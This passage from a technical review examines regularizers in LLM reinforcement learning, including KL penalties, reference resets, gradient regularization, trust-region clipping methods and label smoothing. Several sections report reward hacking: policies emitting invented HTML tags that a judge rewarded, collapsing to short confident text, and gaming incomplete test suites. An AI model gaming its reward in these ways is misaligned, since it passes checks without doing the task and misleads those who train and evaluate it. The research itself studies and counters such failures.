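| Benefit of the penalty, in points | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Benefit as a share of the total gain | 100% | 84% | 32% |

The last two rows, calculated from the win rates, show opposite trends. From the smallest model to the largest, the penalty's benefit doubles in percentage points but falls by two-thirds as a share of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The share falls because the smallest model gains nothing without the penalty, while the largest improves a great deal even without it.

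These results also conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding. The penalty helped even though every run used early stopping, so here it provided a benefit that early stopping could not.

The trend with size is uncertain. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure at 1.5 billion parameters with new reward models and starting policies, the penalized policies' win rates ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a spread larger than the trend across sizes. Other things also changed with policy size. The reward models grew too, because each started from the same fine-tuned model as its policy. The 3-billion-parameter reward model was trained on half as many comparisons as the others, and its policy was tuned over two values of β instead of five.

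A second experiment changed the type of reward but not the task. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K math problems. In some runs, the reward came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. In others, it came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. All runs with a KL penalty used β = 0.05, which was not tuned.

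| Accuracy on GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rule, KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |

When the judge supplied the reward, the penalty's benefit rose from 3.5 points for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters to 53.6 points for the one with 1.5 billion. Without a penalty, the larger policy ended far below its starting accuracy. Unpenalized training produced surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. Because both policies were trained with the same judge, the result supports the argument that more capable policies do more damage when the reward is flawed. The evidence is weak, however, because a single collapse accounts for almost the whole difference, and the figures at 1.5 billion apparently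 come from one run, while those at 0.5 billion are averages of three.

With the rule, the penalty lowered scores by 7.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.5 points at 1.5 billion. The smaller policy started at 3% and had to change much more to solve the problems, so the same β held it back more. The harm from an unnecessary penalty may therefore shrink with model size, even where the benefit of a necessary one grows.

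### When the penalty only delays a collapse

Some rewards favour degenerate responses from the outset. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), policies learned to write programs with their own confidence as the reward, without any test results. The paper measured confidence in four ways, including self-certainty, which is how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. Rewarding confidence helped at first, but the policies soon learned to raise it by writing short, predictable text.

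Without a KL penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on self-certainty reached 15.2% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, around step 50. By step 200, its accuracy had dropped to 9.3% and its responses had shrunk from about 7,350 tokens to about 600. With a penalty of β = 0.005, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and was still 13.0% at step 80, when responses averaged about 1,460 tokens. These final measurements were taken 120 steps apart, so the difference between 13.0% and 9.3% may be due as much to the length of training as to the penalty.

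At this size, the penalized run ended slightly higher than the unpenalized one with two of the other three measures of confidence (14.2% against 13.9%, and 14.1% against 13.3%) and lower with the third (12.7% against 13.9%). With that third reward, the policy collapsed into maximum-length responses without the penalty and towards short ones with it.

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The penalty again slowed the growth of confidence and the loss of variety under all four rewards, but it did not prevent the decline.

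The small β explains part of this. The researchers standardized the rewards, so a gap of 1 between two responses is common. If the rewards stayed fixed, the optimal policy at β = 0.005 would multiply the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e²⁰⁰. That policy has already collapsed, so the penalty mainly affects how quickly training reaches it. A stronger penalty might have stopped the decline while also preventing some of the early improvement.

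The results did not rise or fall consistently with model size. Without a KL penalty in either run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy reached 41.5% when trained on self-certainty and 34.6% when trained on real test results, and the self-certainty run kept its lead to the end. The 1.5-, 4- and 7-billion-parameter models come from different families and had different prior training, which could explain why only the 4-billion-parameter model sustained its performance.

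### Restraint without a reference model

An entropy bonus, which rewards variety, could replace the KL penalty and needs no reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compares the two on Reddit summaries, using Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable at all three sizes. With an entropy bonus at the same learning rate, the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies overoptimized, and the researchers found the 2.8-billion-parameter policy too unstable to include at that rate.

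A tenfold lower learning rate stabilized the smallest and largest policies. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy still overoptimized at all six strengths of the bonus, even at half that learning rate, and it never beat its starting point. The bonus does not explain the stable runs, because the 1-billion-parameter policy did about as well without it.

As the policy moves away from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pushes it back. The entropy bonus does not depend on the reference model. It increases when the responses the policy writes become less probable, which can happen while the policy is drifting towards nonsense. The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it penalized variety. That prevented overoptimization at 1 billion parameters but produced no stable improvement at 2.8 billion.

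KL divergence did not reliably predict overoptimization across model sizes. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at KL divergences that did little harm to the other two, and the penalized 6.9-billion-parameter policy needed only a small KL budget. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the odd result at 2.8 billion parameters could be due to chance. The experiment shows that one value of β can work across a sevenfold range of sizes, but not whether the best β changed within that range, because the main comparison used only that value.

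### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model can become a burden in a long run, because the policy pays for all the useful changes it has already made. Reference resets remove the charge by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. If training reaches its optimum in each round, the first round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

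ref(y | x) × exp( k × r(x, y)/β )

This is also the best policy for a single round with a KL strength of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resetting the reference model on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The proxy rewards were roughly what the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Starting with a smaller β did not match that gold reward. Dividing β by the round number while keeping the original reference model did better than a constant β, but also did not match resets.

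| Win rate against reference summaries | Fixed reference model | With resets | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 |

Resets helped the smaller model more in both families. The same pattern appeared on AlpacaFarm, where resets gained half a point over a fixed reference model at 0.5 billion parameters but lost half a point at 1.5 billion and 3.6 points at 3 billion.

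In the researchers' explanation, when training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score. They argue that a sharp peak in the reward is suspicious, because slight changes to a response seldom change its real quality much. In their runs, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses as the gradient shrank, so each reset started the next round from a region where the reward model was more reliable.

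This suggested a more direct method, gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the gradient and needs no reference model. At each update, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient smaller, and the algorithm adds a multiple of this difference to the ordinary update.

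Replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization gave AlpacaFarm win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% at the three sizes. These were higher than with the best KL penalty by 1.6 points at each of the two smaller sizes and by 6.4 points at 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, gradient regularization also beat both the KL penalty and no regularizer, at both sizes and with both kinds of reward. So a KL penalty can improve greatly on no regularizer and still do worse than another regularizer.

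The theory behind the method treats responses as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete. It also offers no protection from rewards that are wrong over a broad, flat region, as might happen with a reward model that always favours longer answers. All the tests used policies of 3 billion parameters or fewer.

### Why some developers removed the penalty

DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance published in 2025 and used on a 32-billion-parameter policy, has no KL penalty. Neither does Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from the same year with policies of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both train on problems with known answers and use rules to check the final answer.

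A rule-based reward remains accurate when the policy writes something unfamiliar, so the main reason for keeping the policy near its starting point disappears. DAPO adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its initial distribution, which a KL penalty would discourage. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and compute, since training no longer has to keep a reference model in memory and run it on every response.

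The experiments above mostly support this choice. The penalty lowered accuracy on GSM8K when a rule checked the answers. Jin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on test results without a penalty, and its responses stayed above 5,000 tokens while the confidence-trained policies collapsed. But policies can still exploit gaps in what a rule checks. Beigi and colleagues' policies gamed an incomplete set of tests, and the larger ones did so more often.

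Some form of regularization can help even when the reward comes from a sound rule. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics without a regularizer, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000. With gradient regularization, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over the same steps. The difference is small, but it suggests that training without regularization can favour problems the policy already finds easy.

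ProRL, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for very long training runs, kept the penalty although most of its rewards were checkable. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length, whereas DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero started from pretrained models that could not. Staying close to the starting model is worthwhile when that model already reasons well, and the ProRL team found that the penalty helped preserve variety over thousands of steps. As the policy drifted, however, the penalty came to outweigh the reward and progress stalled, so the team reset the reference model and continued training.

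Developers of larger models have differed on whether to use a KL penalty, so size alone evidently did not determine the choice. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, kept one.

### Published values of β

Developers of several open models have published the β they used. Meta used one value for the two smaller Llama 2 models (2023) and half that value for the two larger ones. For Baichuan 2, a Chinese model family from the same year, β fell during training. The values used to train Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-checked rewards are also public.

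| Model | Parameters (billions) | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 | Reward model | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 | 34 and 70 | Reward model | 0.005 |
| Baichuan 2 | 7 and 13 | Reward model | 0.2, falling to 0.005 |
| Tülu 3 | 8 | Rule | 0.05 |
| Tülu 3 | 70 | Rule | 0.07 |
| Tülu 3 | 405 | Rule | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 | Rule | 0.001, with resets |
| DAPO | 32 | Rule | 0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 0.5 to 32 | Rule | 0 |

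Published values of β don't consistently fall with model size. They do fall across Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but Tülu 3 used the same β for its smallest and largest models and a higher one for the model in between. Open-Reasoner-Zero used no penalty at any size.

Llama 2 is the only family in the table in which β fell with size. Meta standardized the reward scores before applying the penalty, so a simple difference in reward scale probably doesn't explain the drop. The drop is also consistent with Ivison and colleagues' finding that the best β fell by about a third with a larger reward model. But Meta didn't publish a comparison of alternative values at each size, so the halving may reflect careful tuning or a few trials on models that were expensive to train.

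Differences in β between model families are even less informative, because β has different units in each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used β = 0.001, one-fiftieth of the 0.05 used for the largest Tülu 3 model. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earned a reward of 10, which at β = 0.05 offsets the penalty on a log-ratio of 10/0.05 = 200 nats between the policy and the reference model. DeepSeek used GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If half the responses in a group are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the gap between right and wrong grows to 2. At β = 0.001, that gap offsets the penalty on 2,000 nats.

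DeepSeek-R1-Zero's KL allowance per response is ten times Tülu 3's, although their values of β differ by a factor of fifty. Response length can account for the remaining tenfold difference. If a Tülu 3 response has 1,000 tokens and a DeepSeek-R1-Zero response has 10,000, both allowances come to 0.2 nats per token. The two values of β can therefore apply about the same restraint to each token.

Resets and run length also complicate the comparison. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which makes 26 rounds. By the formula for resets, 26 rounds at a β of 0.001 are equivalent to one round at a β of about 0.00004 with the original model as reference, if each round reaches its optimum. Real rounds stop short of the optimum, but a β of 0.001 still permits far more total drift with resets than without them. Llama 2's runs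 used a fixed reference model and lasted only 200 to 400 iterations.

Published β values also leave out other ways developers limit how far a policy can optimize a flawed reward. In the later training of R1, for example, DeepSeek used learned reward models for general helpfulness. It found that long training with these rewards led to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

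## Trust regions: limiting how far each update moves the model

A trust region limits how far the policy can move from the recent version of itself that generated the current batch of responses, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model. With each new batch, the limit is measured from the latest policy. The reference resets described earlier are an intermediate case, since a penalty whose reference model changes after every batch restrains only the latest step. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds of limit as versions of one objective, in which the reference can be the previous iteration's policy or a fixed model.

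The KL penalty mainly addresses a flawed reward, while a trust region limits errors in the update itself. These errors occur even when the reward is correct, because responses from an older version of the policy are a poor guide to how to improve a policy that has since changed a lot.

### PPO's clipped objective

In PPO, the policy writes a large batch of responses, and the training program divides the batch into smaller ones and makes an update on each. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the difference with a ratio for each token:

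ρ = (token's probability under the current policy) / (its probability when the response was written)

It also uses an advantage A, which measures how much better the response did than expected. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and uses its group-normalized reward as A. Training maximizes the average over tokens of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A )

If ρ lies outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c, the clip function sets it to the nearer limit. The clip range c is often 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

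Suppose a token had a probability of 30% when the policy wrote it and now has 39%, so ρ is 1.3. If A is +1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective and the token drops out of the update. If A is −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on ρ, so the update pushes the probability back down. When ρ is below 0.8, clipping instead removes tokens with a negative advantage. PPO therefore clips a token only when its update would move the probability further from the sampling policy's.

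Clipping only loosely limits how far an update moves the model. It removes a token's own contribution to the gradient but doesn't reverse the change already made to that token's probability, and updates on other tokens can move that probability further because they change the same parameters. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that PPO cannot enforce a strict trust region.

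### How small steps add up

A policy can stay within the limit on every update and still end up far from where it started. For example, if each batch multiplies a token's probability by 1.2, a token that starts at 0.1% passes 11% after 26 batches.

KL divergence also accumulates across updates, and for small moves it grows with the square of the distance. If each batch moves the policy by 0.001 nats, 100 batches in unrelated directions add up to about 0.1 nats, but 100 in the same direction add up to about 10. Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty were closer to the second case, since divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A trust region alone therefore doesn't limit the total KL divergence from the starting model.

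A trust region can still slow the model's divergence from its initial policy. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO has a built-in penalty on divergence from a recent policy, and that in a well-tuned implementation this also makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. The built-in penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they write that they do not know why. They observed this in their runs but did not vary the clip range to test it. A test would need runs with several clip ranges, scored by a gold reward and compared at equal divergence from the initial policy.

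### Why longer responses need smaller steps

A reward usually applies to a whole response, while PPO's ratios apply to single tokens. To correct exactly for the change in the policy, training would have to weight each response by the product of all its token ratios, but that product varies too much to use. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual methods in effect replace the product with 1 plus the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1, which is accurate only when the deviations are small in total.

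If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the product over 100 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. Over 1,000 tokens the product is 2.7 and the approximation gives 2, and over 10,000 tokens they are about 22,000 and 11. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, so the error is usually smaller, but it still grows with length.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on this error. They measure the change at each position by total variation, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If D is the largest such change at any position, T the maximum length in tokens and ξ the largest absolute reward, the error in the predicted improvement is at most

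2ξ × T(T − 1) × D²

A response ten times as long therefore needs a limit on D about ten times tighter to keep the same guarantee. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. The guarantee is too strict to use directly, since at 1,000 tokens and a D of 0.001 the possible error is about 2ξ, the whole range of the reward. Qi and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for long responses, which depends on the total change over a response instead of T².

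### Stale samples, mismatched software and changing experts

Large runs make it harder to keep the policy close to the one that generated the responses. One reason is that responses are generated token by token, so extra hardware doesn't shorten the wait for a long one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, explain that larger models and longer responses require larger batches to keep the hardware busy, and that developers then split each batch into several updates. By the later updates, the policy has moved further from the one that generated the samples. In asynchronous training, where generation continues while the model updates, several versions of the policy may generate parts of the same response.

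Stale samples also distort GRPO's KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues show that its estimate of the divergence leaves out the ratio ρ. A token whose probability has tripled since sampling should get three times the weight in the penalty, but GRPO leaves its weight unchanged. How strongly a given β restrains the model can therefore change with the number of updates per batch.

The software creates a further gap, because developers generate responses with one program, built for speed, and train with another. The two programs round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a system that removes this mismatch entirely. Tests using that system showed that the mismatch alone was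 enough to destabilize training in a wide range of set-ups.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the problem appeared when its developers scaled up. The reward did not rise until they computed the model's output layer at higher precision, which raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.99. They had not seen the problem in smaller models, but those models also had a simpler architecture, so size may not have been the cause. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) better separates the effects of size and architecture by comparing two models of similar size. The same change of precision removed large spikes in mismatch from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model had no such spikes even without it.

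Mixture-of-experts models add another problem. For each token, a router activates only a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks, and the token's probability then jumps. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 48 layers, Zheng and colleagues found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response. They add that the effect is more prominent in deeper models. Of the three problems, this one is most clearly linked to scale, since many of the largest models use experts.

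### Weights, masks and whole responses

The total ratio for a token is the product of a software part and a staleness part. Suppose the training program assigns a sampled token 1.1 times the probability that the generating program did, and later updates raise that probability by another factor of 1.15, for a total ratio of 1.265. If the token's advantage is positive, a clip at 1.2 on the total ratio removes the token from the update, while the same clip on the staleness part alone keeps it.

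Truncated importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. A token that is now twice as likely counts double. These weights can become huge for rare tokens, so the method caps them. With a cap of 5, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues used, a token whose probability rises from 1% to 10% gets a weight of 5 instead of 10. A stricter version drops the unreliable tokens or whole responses (*FP8-RL*, 2026).

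Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), introduced with MiniMax-M1, caps a token's weight when its ratio is too high, whereas PPO's clipping removes the token. MiniMax's researchers wanted this because their base model rarely produced words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning. The ratios for these words rose quickly, so PPO's clipping removed them after the first of 16 rounds of updates on each batch. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses the method.

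Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips the entire response if that ratio leaves a narrow range. Zheng, Liu and colleagues used a range from 0.9997 to 1.0004. A large change in one token's probability matters less because it is averaged with the others, which let the researchers train their mixture-of-experts model without special treatment of the experts. But a limit on the mean permits more total change in longer responses. At 1.0004, the probability of a 1,000-token response can rise by a factor of 1.5, and that of a 10,000-token response by a factor of 55.

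Like PPO, Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks only updates that move the model away from the sampling policy, but it measures the move by the change in probability instead of the ratio. In its simplest form, it compares the token's probability before and after. The table shows how much weight each method gives a token's gradient in three cases. PPO's limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and CISPO's cap is also set to 1.2 for comparison. DPPO's threshold is a probability change of 0.1. The GSPO row assumes a 1,000-token response in which no other token has changed.

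| Method | Common token, 0.30 to 0.39, positive advantage | Rare token, 0.0001 to 0.01, positive advantage | Dominant token, 0.99 to 0.80, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| CISPO | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Truncated importance sampling, cap of 5 | 1.3 | 5 | 0.81 |
| GSPO | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| DPPO | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |

The last two columns use examples from Qi and colleagues. The rare token's ratio is 100, although its probability has risen by only about one percentage point. The dominant token's probability has fallen by 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is still within PPO's range. Of the five methods, only DPPO blocks the dominant token's change.

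Large changes in a token's probability seem to matter most for stability. Starting from an unstable method with no trust region, Qi and colleagues blocked only updates on negative-advantage tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, yet blocking them stabilized training. Blocking only those with falls of 0.8 or more did not.

For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also use routing replay, which means recording which experts were active and reusing that selection during the updates. One version replays the experts that the training program selected for the old policy, which reduces the effect of staleness. Another replays the experts that the generating program selected, which reduces the software mismatch as well. Both versions add another error because they alter the policy that training optimizes.

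### Staleness at a fixed size

The clearest evidence on when clipping is useful comes from a single model size. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems and varied the number of updates per batch. With one update, training was stable without clipping as long as importance weights corrected for the software mismatch. Without those weights, it soon collapsed. With two or four updates, runs that lacked either clipping or routing replay collapsed early. Replaying the experts chosen by the training program worked better at two updates, while replaying those chosen by the generating program worked better at four and eight.

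So clipping went from having no benefit to preventing collapse, though the number of parameters stayed the same. The researchers deliberately generated text at lower precision than they used for training, which makes the mismatch more severe than in many runs, but they used the same precision settings at every level of staleness.

Stale data can lower accuracy even with clipping. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates per batch rose towards 16, with or without the paper's proposed correction. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping individual tokens increased the mismatch in an 8-billion-parameter model and lowered its scores on competition mathematics. Discarding whole responses with too much mismatch kept the run stable.

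Researchers also disagree about which probabilities the trust region should be measured from. Qi and colleagues found that an otherwise stable run collapsed when they measured distance from the old policy's probabilities as recomputed by the training program, instead of those the generating program had used. Zheng, Lin and colleagues clipped relative to the recomputed probabilities and had stable runs with routing replay. Those runs also used truncated importance sampling, which made training collapse sooner in Qi and colleagues' tests. Different settings may explain some of the conflict, since the zero-mismatch study found that carefully configured combinations of existing corrections came close to its mismatch-free baseline.

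Methods other than trust regions can also correct the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) traces its growth during training partly to noisy gradients. A schedule that adjusts the learning rate when average response length surges, an early sign of instability, stabilized training at several model sizes. Another option is to make the two programs agree exactly, but this slows generation and, according to *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), does not fully remove the mismatch in asynchronous training.

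### Trust regions at several model sizes

Training a small model can fail without a trust region. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods without a trust region, including CISPO, collapsed as the mismatch grew, even though such training uses very low learning rates. In larger runs with a dense 8-billion-parameter model and several versions of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO again stayed stable, while the comparison methods were often unstable.

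These runs show that smaller models benefit too. They don't show whether the benefit grows with scale, because the models of different sizes also differ in architecture and training data, and because collapse is a yes-or-no outcome that gives little information about how large the benefit is.

*Tmax* comes closer to a comparison of strengths. Ivison and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with a DPPO threshold of 0.1, no KL penalty and samples up to four steps old. They kept every setting the same from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Scores on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of such tasks, rose by 11.1 points at 2 billion parameters, 20.7 at 4 billion, 16.2 at 9 billion and 3.2 at 27 billion. The researchers attribute the small gain at 27 billion to a stronger starting model, which came from a newer series.

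One threshold therefore worked across a thirteenfold range of sizes. It may not have been the best threshold at any of them, since the team did not publish a sweep by size. They also reported each run's best checkpoint, which would hide any later collapse. Collapses were common during development, often after 300 steps. With less noise from the computing infrastructure, a run that would have collapsed at that point could instead train smoothly to step 1,000.

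Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. In preference tuning with a learned reward model, Qi and colleagues found that DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO for policies with 4 and 9 billion parameters. A higher proxy reward can mean more overoptimization, so this is weak evidence of a better policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy also achieved a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2, but a model also judges that benchmark.

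### The return of regularization with tool use

Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes regularization returning in 2026 for agents that use tools, after developers of reasoning models had often dropped the KL penalty. The new limits are on drift from the sampling policy rather than from the initial model. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, asynchronous training may spread those turns over several versions of the policy, and mismatches between the two programs accumulate. Drift from the sampling policy then causes a failure before drift from the initial model does.

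According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 and the Kimi models, for example, use no penalty towards a reference model and instead exclude tokens whose probabilities have diverged too far. But Ackermann and colleagues report that Kimi K2's developers kept a KL penalty. Both could be right if that penalty measured distance from a recent policy.

The *Tmax* project, which Lambert co-wrote, provides the most specific evidence. Instability was absent below 5 assistant turns and increased past 10. This suggests that more turns may contribute to instability, but tasks that take more turns also tend to be harder and produce longer text. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team removed it.

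### Parameters, length or asynchrony

The need for a trust region appears to grow mainly with the length and staleness of training samples. The evidence is strongest for staleness, because Zheng, Lin and colleagues varied it while keeping the model fixed. The case for length rests on the mathematics and on the observations from *Tmax*. There is no comparable evidence for the number of parameters, and the collapses at 1.5 billion parameters are evidence against assuming that small models are safe.

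Model size still matters indirectly, because developers of larger models tend to use mixture-of-experts architectures, bigger batches and asynchronous generation, all of which widen the gap between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained. A developer who tests clipping on a small dense model, with short responses and one update per batch, may find no benefit and then see the large run collapse without it. A small test is more informative if it uses the same response length, number of updates per batch and software as the large run, although a dense model cannot reproduce the effect of changes in which experts are active.

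## Label smoothing and other regularizers of the preference loss

Label smoothing limits how much a model can learn from any single comparison, whereas KL penalties and trust regions limit how far the policy moves. Smoothing is useful because some recorded preferences are wrong. *RE-PO* attributes the errors in large preference datasets to annotators' mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and careless or hostile raters. Developers can apply smoothing when training a reward model or running DPO. The evidence on model size is more limited than for the KL penalty, and most of it compares only two sizes or comes from supervised fine-tuning.

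### What smoothing does to one comparison

Let m be the score margin, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(m). Smoothing assumes that the label is right with probability 1 − ε and averages the loss over both possibilities:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The definition of σ implies that log σ(−m) = log σ(m) − m. Substituting this gives

loss = −log σ(m) + ε × m

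The smoothed loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus a charge of ε for each unit of margin. Its slope is ε − σ(−m), which is zero when

m = log( (1 − ε)/ε )

At ε = 0.1 the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2, and the smoothed loss rises again beyond it.

For a reward model, this fixes the scale of the scores, which otherwise tends to grow with model size. Clear training pairs end up with about the same margin at every model size, so β should be easier to carry over from a small reward model to a large one. No experiment in this literature seems designed to test this.

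In DPO the margin is βΔ, where Δ is the shift in log-odds towards the preferred response. Smoothing therefore caps the useful shift at log((1 − ε)/ε)/β:

| Smoothing rate ε | Best score margin | Best Δ at β = 0.1, in nats | Best Δ at β = 0.01, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 22 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 14 | 139 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 41 |

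The cap works like IPO's finite target, but usual smoothing rates set the cap much higher. IPO's target is 5 nats at β = 0.1, and matching it would take an ε of about 0.38. Like the rest of the DPO loss, the cap doesn't prevent drift towards responses that nobody rated.

At β = 0.01, a run that stops at a shift of 20 nats stays far below the cap of 220. Smoothing then lowers the gradient weight on each pair from about 0.5β to 0.4β, a change that Adam largely cancels. If larger models work best with a smaller β, as the Pythia experiments suggest, a fixed ε will restrain them less.

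### Conservative and robust DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed the smoothed version in 2023 as conservative DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed an alternative for data in which a known share ε of the labels has been flipped at random. Their loss simplifies to

loss = −log σ(m) − ( ε/(1 − 2ε) ) × m

Conservative DPO penalizes the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, while robust DPO rewards it, which makes sense because flipped labels already pull the average margin towards zero.

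Suppose ten people would all prefer the same response, but one of the ten recorded labels is flipped. The optimal margin under ordinary DPO is then 2.2. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 lowers it to 1.5. Robust DPO exactly cancels the effect of the flipped label, which restores the loss for clean data, under which the optimal margin has no limit.

The difference is also visible in how hard each loss pushes the margin upwards. These values are for ε = 0.1 and leave out the common factor β:

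| Score margin | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

Robust DPO keeps increasing the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, however large it gets. When a pair's label is flipped, it trains the model in the wrong direction more strongly than standard DPO does. It relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, so that the errors cancel across similar pairs.

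Chowdhury and colleagues tested both losses on GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters), which they trained to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, from 0 to 1. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs, then trained policies either with DPO for 1,000 steps or with PPO, using a reward model learned from the same pairs.

| Labels and loss | Reward with DPO | Reward with PPO |
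|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing helped when applied to the reward model but hurt when applied to DPO, possibly because in DPO it limits how far the policy itself can shift. A reward model with small margins still ranks the responses, so PPO can keep optimizing against it. The DPO result also depends on when training stops. At step 400, conservative DPO, which uses smoothing, scored 0.82, while ordinary DPO scored 0.72.

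### Memorizing wrong labels or averaging them out

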